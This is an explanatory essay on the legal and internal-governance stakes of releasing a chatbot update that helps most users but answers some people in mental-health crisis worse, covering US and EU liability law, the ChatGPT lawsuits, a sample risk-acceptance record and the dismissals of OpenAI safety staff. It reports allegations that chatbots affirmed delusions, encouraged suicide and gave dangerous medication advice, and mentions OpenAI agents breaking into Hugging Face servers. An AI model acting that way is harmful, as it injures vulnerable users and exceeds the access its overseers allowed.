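| New medical answers, with the old replies for everyone in crisis | 31.2 | Yes, if anyone could have built it |

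Someone hurt by a bad crisis reply would probably lose a lawsuit if the only alternative was the old version, but would have a strong case if the developer had a working classifier and left it switched off. The legal test adds up harm across people and gives no extra weight to the worse off, so it resembles the simplest of the moral positions. Like nearly all of those positions, it makes the search for a safer design decisive.

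California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff there need only show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A plaintiff can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), this argument is made by the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager whose suicide led to the best-known suit against OpenAI. If a court accepted it, the update's better medical answers would not matter. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and a language model may be too complicated for that.

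A plaintiff can also sue for negligence, which concerns the company's conduct more than the product. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the size of that harm. By this formula, a company that refused to spend $2 million a year to keep the old crisis replies would be negligent if the injuries they would have prevented did more than about $385,000 of damage each, on average.

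### Warnings and rare sensitivities

A product can also be defective because the company failed to give a reasonable warning. Comment k to section 2 of the Restatement covers people with unusual sensitivities, such as allergies. The company must warn if a substantial number of people are allergic to an ingredient and consumers don't generally know about the ingredient or its danger. The Restatement doesn't set a percentage for "substantial", but a plaintiff normally has to show that at least one other person is affected. The more severe the reaction, the fewer people are needed to count as a substantial number.

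Applied to a chatbot by analogy, the comment would almost certainly require a warning about the update, because 10,000 people in crisis every week is a substantial number and the injuries are serious. A developer that knew of only one user's strange reaction might not have to warn anybody.

Under another comment, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of its product must do so if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. Few people in crisis would heed a warning, so a developer with a working classifier could not warn users instead of using it.

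The rule for prescription drugs is much more lenient. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that helps one class therefore passes, even if it would badly hurt another. Clozapine, which treats schizophrenia but can destroy white blood cells, would pass easily.

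Almost any chatbot would pass such a test too, because it is bound to help somebody. But the drug rule, section 6(c), depends on doctors giving a drug only to patients it suits, which is why the maker's main duty is to warn doctors. Nobody decides which users an ordinary chatbot suits. The case for applying the rule would be stronger for a mental health chatbot available only through clinics. Even for drugs, few courts have adopted the rule, and Nebraska's supreme court rejected it in 2000.

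### How knowledge leads to punitive damages

A plaintiff can win a strict liability claim over a design without proving that the company knew about the defect. In California, claims about missing warnings cover risks that the company knew of or could have discovered from the best scientific knowledge of the time. Avoiding tests therefore does little to protect a company from having to compensate people.

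Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a jury can add to compensation to punish the defendant. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable conduct" in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety, so the company need not have intended harm. An officer, director or managing agent must also have been personally at fault, or have authorized or approved the conduct, so a tester's warning that no senior person saw would not be enough by itself.

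Families who sue over a death in California usually bring both their own claim for wrongful death and a *survival action*, which continues the claim the dead person would have had. One reason is that, of the two, California allows punitive damages only in the survival action.

Punitive damages can be far larger than the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If everyone injured by a bad crisis reply in a year won $1 million in compensation, the total would be $15.6 million, and punitive damages at nine times that would add $140.4 million. Not everyone would sue or win, but the threat of such awards explains why companies have worried about their own safety documents since the Ford Pinto case.

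A developer can know about a risk without consciously disregarding it. If it found the higher failure rate, sent crisis conversations to the old model and kept working on a repair, it could show a jury that it had acted on what it learned. Its defense would be much weaker if its executives had read the same result and done nothing, even if the update reduced injuries overall.

In strict liability cases, California lets a plaintiff use a company's later fix as evidence that a safer design was possible, which federal courts generally don't allow. This gives a company a slight reason to delay fixing its product while a suit is pending. Delaying would be a mistake, because every new injury after the company learned of the problem would be stronger evidence of conscious disregard than the fix would be of a defect.

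### What the ChatGPT plaintiffs allege

Most of the California suits over ChatGPT are now coordinated in one proceeding, JCCP 5431, in which judges handle shared evidence and legal questions together but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined 12 suits on February 3. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines opposed it. The original request covered eight suits, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were between 16 and 48 years old. Four of the eight suits also claim negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. The plaintiffs' motion cites California's law against assisting suicide.

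By December 1, 2026, the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The February order had paused every case until a coordinating judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Schulman was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. An early trial therefore looks unlikely.

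The Raines' claims about what OpenAI knew are the most detailed. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT was originally instructed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this with instructions to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline without stopping it, as his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. It accuses executives of knowing that, without guardrails, features that encouraged attachment would endanger minors and other vulnerable users, and of launching anyway.

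Changes to written instructions should be fairly easy to prove, but they don't prove what OpenAI knew. Ending a conversation abruptly could also hurt a suicidal person, so OpenAI may have adopted the new rule to protect users. The claim of conscious disregard would be much stronger if OpenAI had test results showing that the new instructions led to worse replies. Seven suits filed in November 2025 come closer to this, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

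After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, relatives and injured survivors filed seven suits (Michigan Public, 2026). They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities.

Other suits concern users with medical conditions. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations against OpenAI are true.

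### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its court filing, the company stated that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had misused the product. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively from his chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

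Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts could help either side. Under the *eggshell skull* rule, a defendant whose wrongful act injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury, even if a sturdier person would have been fine. But the family must prove that ChatGPT contributed to his death, which is harder if he was already at high risk. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had a safeguard, but not that the rest of the conversation was safe.

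Product law generally expects companies to guard against misuse they can foresee. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning, so it could hardly claim now that it can't foresee such use. But it published the estimate six months after Adam's death, so the figure doesn't establish what the company knew when he was using ChatGPT.

In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is also contesting a First Amendment free-speech defense. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but it looks like a poor fit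 for text that a company's own model wrote.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies to products, not services, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". The most useful ruling so far came from a federal judge in Florida in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The judge wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress failed.

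The judge was deciding whether the suit could continue, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true. The companies settled in January 2026, before a trial or appeal could test her ruling, which does not bind California's courts. In April, a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit over a murder-suicide go ahead, but that ruling was about overlap with a state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In the coordinated California cases, whether ChatGPT is a product was still a central issue at the start of December.

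A court could treat a chatbot's features as products without treating all its text that way. A memory that lasts between conversations, or the lack of an age check, is easy to call a design feature. A reply that affirms a delusion is harder to classify, because it is both a piece of text and a result of training. National Law Review notes that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular design choice, so plaintiffs may struggle to identify a better design. However, a plaintiff may not need to explain the model's inner workings if an earlier version did better on the same test. In a suit over GPT-5.1, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant would be an obvious candidate for the better design, although a court would also consider what the newer model did better.

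Whether an AI system legally counts as a "product" matters less than the amount of debate might suggest, because negligence law covers services too. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. If a developer knew about a failure and could have reduced it at little expense, negligence may be easy to prove. Losing the argument that the system is a product would hurt plaintiffs most when the company had been reasonably careful.

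### The states' suits

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states cite suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and they use whistleblowers' statements to argue that it should have known about the dangers.

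Florida had brought a similar suit in June. Texas sued later in October, accusing OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI therefore faces such claims from at least ten states.

A company's knowledge matters differently in a deception claim. The states need to show that what OpenAI told the public differed from the truth, which can be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. A developer can reduce that difference by publishing bad results, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.1 system card. But a parent who reads in an app store that an app is suitable for children aged 13 and over is unlikely to look for a system card, so a warning in the card may not make up for the app store's reassuring statement.

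### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, even when people use it over the internet, which settles for the EU much of what is still argued in the United States. The developer is liable for a defect whether or not it was careless. Compensation can cover medically recognized harm to psychological health as well as physical injury.

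A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group for whom the product is intended. A chatbot sold to people with depression would have to meet their needs. If the maker of a general chatbot tested it on crisis conversations, those tests would show that it foresaw people in crisis using the product, even if it says it never intended the product for them.

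A company can normally escape liability if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, though countries may remove this defense. A developer that found the failure in its own tests can't use this defense. The developer also remains responsible for defects that arise from later updates under its control. If it refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

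The directive's introduction excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could therefore try to avoid liability by arguing that a bad reply is wrong information rather than a fault in the software. Courts will have to decide, but the argument seems weak when the complaint is about a repeatable failure caused by how the developer trained the model.

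The EU's AI Act imposes duties before a system is released. Article 9 covers *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, education and medical devices. Providers must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. They must test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, and judge the remaining risk to be acceptable. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

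This is the closest any major law comes to regulating the decision itself, but it lets the provider decide what is acceptable and does not forbid trading one group's safety for another's. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Amendments have postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the act lists separately, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot generally falls outside the high-risk category.

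Article 5 of the EU AI Act includes a ban that has applied to ordinary chatbots since February 2025. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if their aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behavior in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that knew its chatbot's warmth was making disabled users dependent, and kept it because those users returned more often, would be at real risk of violating the ban. An update that only makes the chatbot answer some people badly probably would not count as exploiting them.

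### Companion chatbot laws

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs through humanlike conversation, and exempts tools such as customer service bots. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The operator must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

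New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect on January 1, 2027, and add protections for minors. Washington's law covers eating disorders and bars techniques that manipulate minors into using the chatbot longer.

These laws are useful minimums, but an operator can follow them and still fail the people they are meant to protect. They mostly require a procedure and do little to specify how often it must work. If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine the kind of referrals that SB 243 now requires. The law doesn't require a protocol for mania, psychosis or emotional dependence. Several of its protections for minors also depend on the operator knowing a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users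 are.

### Reporting a known hazard

In the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a consumer product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty applies even if no one has been hurt. But the law defines a consumer product as an "article", which covers a heater and probably the software inside it. Whether the definition covers a chatbot that people use through a website is doubtful.

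The law applies more readily to software in products such as cars and medical devices. Carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, and Waymo's recall over school buses shows that this duty can cover driving software. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and a device can consist entirely of software. The maker of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could therefore have a reporting duty that the maker of a general chatbot doesn't, even if the general chatbot has far more depressed users.

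California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report certain critical incidents to the state. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a hundred separate suicides would not qualify on that basis. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but this figure won't show how many users in crisis got a harmful reply.

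The EU comes closer by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system indirectly led to. A developer that finds a dangerous failure in testing, before any known injury, may have to record it. But for an ordinary chatbot, neither American nor European law clearly requires the developer to tell a regulator before release.

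### Where law and ethics differ

A developer can sometimes harm people without owing them compensation. American courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the injury. The hypothetical update accounts for only a third of the serious injuries that follow bad crisis replies, so if the injured people sue over its release, all of them could lose. They would do better to argue that any bad reply of this kind is a defect, whichever version produced it.

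The law also gives little weight to harms that are hard to turn into a claim. If a warmer chatbot leads thousands of people to withdraw from their friends, few of them will have a diagnosis, a clear date of injury or any wish to sue. A company could follow every companion chatbot law and release that version only because most users enjoy it, which would be lawful in much of the United States but very hard to justify.

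Releasing the hypothetical update with routing is easier to defend morally than legally. It will prevent many injuries, but the people it protects won't know that it did, and the people it harms may sue. They could also use the developer's careful tests as evidence against it, although juries can distinguish a hard choice from indifference.

Laws meant to protect vulnerable people can also block help for them. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. A randomized trial found that the chatbot Therabot reduced depression, but a company that offered something like it directly to Illinois patients as therapy would probably break the law. The same patients can lawfully discuss their depression with a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment, as long as its maker doesn't call it therapy.

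## What the internal record should contain

A developer that releases an update it knows will hurt some people may have to explain the decision years later, when the staff who made it have left and the outcome is known. A record written before release preserves what those staff knew and why they went ahead. Writing it can also change the decision, because an executive who has to describe the harm and sign the record has a good reason to ask for one more test or safeguard first.

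The law requires parts of such a record for medical devices and some other products, but the developer of an ordinary chatbot mostly decides for itself what to write down. It can borrow from ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices; the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023; and NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which covers how the agency's managers may accept a risk to human life.

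### The fields and what each prevents

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The failure mode in plain words | Readers mistaking a danger for a minor quality problem |
| Who is affected and how many, with a range | A guess turning into a fact as people repeat it |
| Severity | A rare death getting the same attention as a common annoyance |
| Results for the group, apart from the average | A gain for most users hiding a loss for a few |
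| Baselines | A switch to whichever comparison looks best |
| Safeguards tried and rejected, with reasons | A later claim that nothing could have been done |
| Who gains and who loses | A transfer of risk passing for an improvement |
| Residual risk | Approval of a risk that nobody has stated |
| Dissent in the dissenters' own words | Managers softening an objection as they pass it up |
| The person who accepts the risk | A harmful release that nobody decided on |
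| Withdrawal thresholds | Staff moving the limit once bad results arrive |
| Expiry date | A temporary exception becoming permanent |
| A check of public statements | The company telling users something its own staff know to be untrue |

The entries on safeguards and alternatives need extra detail. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must first try to remove a danger through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users. It must also check whether each safeguard creates new dangers. A developer that routes people in crisis to an older model should therefore record how false alarms affect users who are not in crisis. NASA managers must document the advantages and drawbacks of each alternative they considered, so a later reader can tell whether they overlooked a better option or rejected it.

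NIST asks organizations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure. If the record omits an unmeasured risk, such as slow-growing emotional dependence, a reader may take the omission as evidence that the risk does not exist.

Under NASA's rules, a manager who cancels a promised test may be accepting a risk, and must justify the cancellation as they would any other risk. A chatbot developer following the same rule would need a signature to drop its crisis tests to meet a launch date. NASA managers also track the combined effect of all the risks they have accepted, which would reveal a series of small losses to the same group.

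Neither ISO 14971 nor the NIST framework sets a maximum acceptable risk. The manufacturer or developer chooses its own limit, so it could follow either one carefully and still approve a bad tradeoff. A medical device usually helps the same patients it endangers, so comparing its total benefits and risks is less likely to hide harm to one group behind benefits to another. A chatbot update can help one group while endangering another, so its developer should list the gains and losses for each group separately.

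For the last field, a named person must compare the record with the launch post, the system card, the app store description and support staff's answers. Different teams write these, so a company can contradict itself without anyone intending to lie. The comparison takes time, which a fast launch schedule may not allow. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and published an essay in October 2026 arguing that the sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

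### Vague words and missing owners at General Motors

In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. A compensation fund set up by GM later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. His 2014 report describes engineers who knew early on that the switch could cut the power but classed the fault as a "customer convenience" issue because drivers could still steer and brake. They did not understand that the airbags would fail too. A plain description of what happened to the car, and then to the people inside, might have led somebody to ask about the airbags years earlier.

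GM had also taught its staff to write vaguely. In training material, it told them to replace "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Staff left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers because the word might attract regulators' attention. That would have made it harder for dealers to find advice on cars that stalled.

An AI developer can easily do the same. "Reduced policy adherence in sensitive contexts" is accurate, but an executive would learn almost nothing from it. "When a user with bipolar disorder announces that they have stopped taking their medication, the chatbot sometimes congratulates them" is much harder to misunderstand. NASA's handbook has a one-sentence template for this, covering the present condition, what might go wrong, who or what it would affect, and the consequence.

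The switch problem passed through many committees at GM, but Valukas could not find any one person who had been responsible for a decision about it. Employees described a "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that no one intends to carry out, and a "GM salute", with arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. NASA requires one person, not a committee, to be accountable for each accepted risk. Naming one person in the record gives worried staff someone to go to and gives that person a reason to read the evidence, though it doesn't make the decision wiser.

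### A completed record

The following record covers the invented update with routing in place and the classifier at its middle setting. Its writers expect a repair in ten weeks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | When a user in a mental health crisis asks for support, the chatbot sometimes agrees with a delusion or a dangerous plan. The update does this in 3% of relevant replies, up from 2%. |
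| Who is affected | About 10,000 people a week, possibly as many as 40,000. The classifier sends about 80% of them to the old version and misses the rest. |
| Severity | Hospitalization, permanent injury or death. The estimate that 1 in 1,000 bad replies leads to a serious injury is a guess. It could be 1 in 250. |
| Results for the group | 220 bad replies a week, compared with 200 before the update. Nobody has measured harm that develops over several weeks. |
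| Baselines | Main comparison: the old version for everyone, with 52.0 serious injuries a year. Also considered: the update without routing, with 36.4. |
| Safeguards rejected | A more sensitive classifier: no overall benefit. A warning alone: most people in crisis would not heed it. A ban on 200,000 people with a relevant diagnosis: most are well at any given time and would lose a useful service. |
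| Who gains and who loses | Medical errors cause about 21 fewer serious injuries a year. Bad replies to people in crisis cause about 1 more, all among people the classifier misses. About 99,900 people flagged by mistake each week go without the better medical answers. |
| Residual risk | About 32 serious injuries a year: 11 from bad crisis replies and 21 from medical errors. |
| Dissent | Clinical lead: "The people we miss are probably the ones who write most strangely, and I expect the update to do worse with them than 3%. We should read 500 of their conversations before we launch." |
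| Risk accepted by | The chief executive, by name, with the date. |
| Withdrawal thresholds | More than 260 bad crisis replies in a week: use the more sensitive classifier setting and find the cause. Serious injuries caused by more than 1 in 200 bad replies: restore the old version. |
| Expiry | Ten weeks after release, or sooner if the model or classifier changes. |
| Public statements | The launch post may say that the update roughly halves dangerous medical errors. It may not say that the update is safer for everyone, and it must mention the worse crisis replies. |

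This fits on two pages, and an executive can read it in ten minutes. The test results and calculations belong in an appendix.

The thresholds should follow from the estimates. A weekly count of 260 bad replies is halfway between the 220 expected with routing and the 300 expected without it. Chance alone would push the count that high less than once in five years, but if the classifier stopped working, the count would pass 260 almost every week. To include the people the live classifier misses, the company would have to search past conversations again with a slower, more thorough method and have clinicians check the results.

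The other threshold is partly a moral choice. With routing, the update adds 20 bad replies a week, or 1,040 a year. If 1 in 50 of them caused a serious injury, the harm would roughly equal the benefit. The record sets the threshold at 1 in 200 because its authors decided to count an injury to someone in crisis four times as heavily as other injuries. A reader who disagrees with that weight can see where it affects the decision.

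Whoever accepts the risk should answer the dissent in writing. Even if the clinical lead is right and the missed users account for half of the additional bad replies, the 2.6 extra injuries a year would still be far fewer than the 21 or so prevented elsewhere. That is a good answer if the aim is to minimize total injuries, but it does little for the missed users. Reading 500 conversations might take a week, and delaying the release that long would allow about 0.4 injuries from medical errors. The chief executive could reasonably release the update and promise to have the conversations read within a week, as long as the promise is recorded with a date.

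A ten-week limit also lowers the stakes of the decision. Over that period, the estimates imply about 0.2 additional injuries among people in crisis and about 4 fewer among everyone else. If the repair is late, the approval lapses and someone has to argue for the release again, using what the company has learned by then.

### Who should sign

The person who signs to accept the risk needs the power to delay the launch and pay for the repair. A safety manager who can do neither should not be the one to accept the risk, because the signature would only give others someone to blame. For harm as serious as that in the hypothetical update, the right person is usually the chief executive or the executive in charge of the product.

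The person who accepts the risk should not be the only one to sign. At NASA, specialists in safety, engineering and health, called *technical authorities*, also sign. Each states whether the evidence is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept this risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If a technical authority disagrees, the decision moves up one level. Even if everyone agrees, the manager must report the accepted risk one level up, so that someone keeps track of the total risk.

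At a chatbot company, the equivalent would be a clinical or safety lead whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. If that person objected, the decision would go to the chief executive, or to the board if the chief executive had already signed. This matters most when one executive runs both the product and the safety program, as Simo did when OpenAI launched GPT-5.1. The staff who ran the tests should also confirm that the record reports their results accurately. Lawyers can advise on the record, but they should not rewrite the description of the harm.

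It is sensible to require the full procedure when an identifiable group could be seriously injured. NASA does not require it for every minor risk, and a chatbot company that required it for every bug would soon collect hundreds of meaningless signatures. A company with five employees may have no independent specialist, but it can pay an outside clinician to review two pages.

### Who can speak for users who cannot be asked

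When a NASA decision puts people at risk, the manager must sign it, and an official spokesperson for those who will take the risk, such as astronauts or test pilots, must formally consent on their behalf. Their supervisors must also formally consent, which is useful because an astronaut may be reluctant to turn down a dangerous mission.

Astronauts are trained volunteers who know a great deal about the danger, but someone who opens a chatbot during a manic episode hasn't agreed to the risk, and the developer usually can't ask. NASA faces a similar problem with people on the ground who might be hit by debris. Its Administrator, who at least answers to an elected government, consents on behalf of the public. If a developer copied that arrangement, its chief executive would consent for the users, so the company would be giving itself permission.

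Research ethics is a better model. Under US federal rules, a board that reviews research on prisoners must include a prisoner or someone with the background to represent prisoners. Researchers who study children generally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The principle behind these rules is that the person running a project should not also speak for the people it may hurt.

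For the invented update, the best spokespeople would probably be people who have recovered from such crises, together with a clinician who treats people in crisis. Those who have recovered may know things the clinician doesn't, such as how a warning reads at four in the morning. The clinician sees patients who are too ill to take part and can say how typical an experience is. Families can help too, though their interests sometimes conflict with the user's, most obviously when a relative is the source of the danger.

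No such group can consent for 10,000 strangers, and a company should not present the group's approval as their agreement. The group can still object, and a developer should let its representatives see the full results, write their objection into the record, and send the decision to the board. OpenAI's council on well-being unanimously opposed the planned erotic chats, but its role was advisory. A right to take objections to the board would give representatives more influence than an advisory role does, without letting them block a release on their own.

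A veto would go too far, because people in crisis are not the only users at risk. The update would prevent medical errors from injuring about 21 people a year, and those people can't be asked either. A patient who depends on accurate medical answers should also take part in the discussion, so that the process doesn't protect only the group the company thought to invite.

Representatives need independence, since a company can choose agreeable people or stop consulting those who object. It would help to give them fixed terms, payment that doesn't depend on the outcome, and the freedom to publish a general statement of disagreement. Confidentiality is a difficulty because unreleased test results may be valuable to competitors, but the company can ask representatives to protect technical details without forbidding them to say that they objected.

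### Recorded dissent and the OpenAI dismissals

Objections are useful only if the decision-maker reads them in a form the objector would recognize. Some testers had misgivings about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before OpenAI released it, and a summary such as "minor concerns about tone" could hide such misgivings. The record should therefore quote each objection directly and name the person who made it, unless they prefer to remain anonymous. It should also state whether anyone was asked and had no objection, because a blank entry may mean either that people agreed or that they were afraid to object.

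Events at OpenAI show why employees may hesitate. The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

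When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but gave no specifics (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

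The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

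Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. An employer may have good reasons not to publish the details of a misconduct case, including fairness to the people involved, and a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. As far as is known, the case didn't involve anyone objecting to the release of a product that would hurt vulnerable users, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI punishes that kind of dissent.

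But the dismissals can discourage dissent even if they were justified. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Wang went further and told colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. An employee who believes this will not put a strong objection in a decision record under their own name.

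An earlier dismissal bore more directly on a release decision. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan for erotic chats, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Again, the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A dated record of her objection would at least show what she opposed and when.

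A company can reduce these doubts with little effort. Before the work begins, it can write down what staff may share with outside evaluators, and it can give the reasons for any dismissal in writing. If the person being dismissed recently filed a dissent, a board committee outside their chain of command could review the decision before it takes effect. The committee could still approve a dismissal for misconduct after seeing the evidence, and the company could then better answer an accusation of retaliation.

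### What the Ford Pinto memo was

Many executives fear that a candid record will be read aloud to a jury, often with the Ford Pinto in mind. The Pinto was a small car sold in the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing each Pinto for $11, so it left the car as it was.

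In 1973 Ford estimated that changes costing $11 a vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles.

| Cost of the changes | Value of the harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million | 180 deaths × $200,000 = $36 million |
| | 180 burn injuries × $67,000 = $12.1 million |
| | 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $1.5 million |
| **Total: $137.5 million** | **Total: about $49.5 million** |

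Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, corrected the rest of the story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of his findings, the memo concerned American cars in general, not the Pinto in particular. Ford had prepared it for federal regulators to argue against a proposed rule on fuel leaks, and the figures covered fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The regulators had supplied the value of $200,000 for a life. Ford's engineers did not use the memo to design the Pinto.

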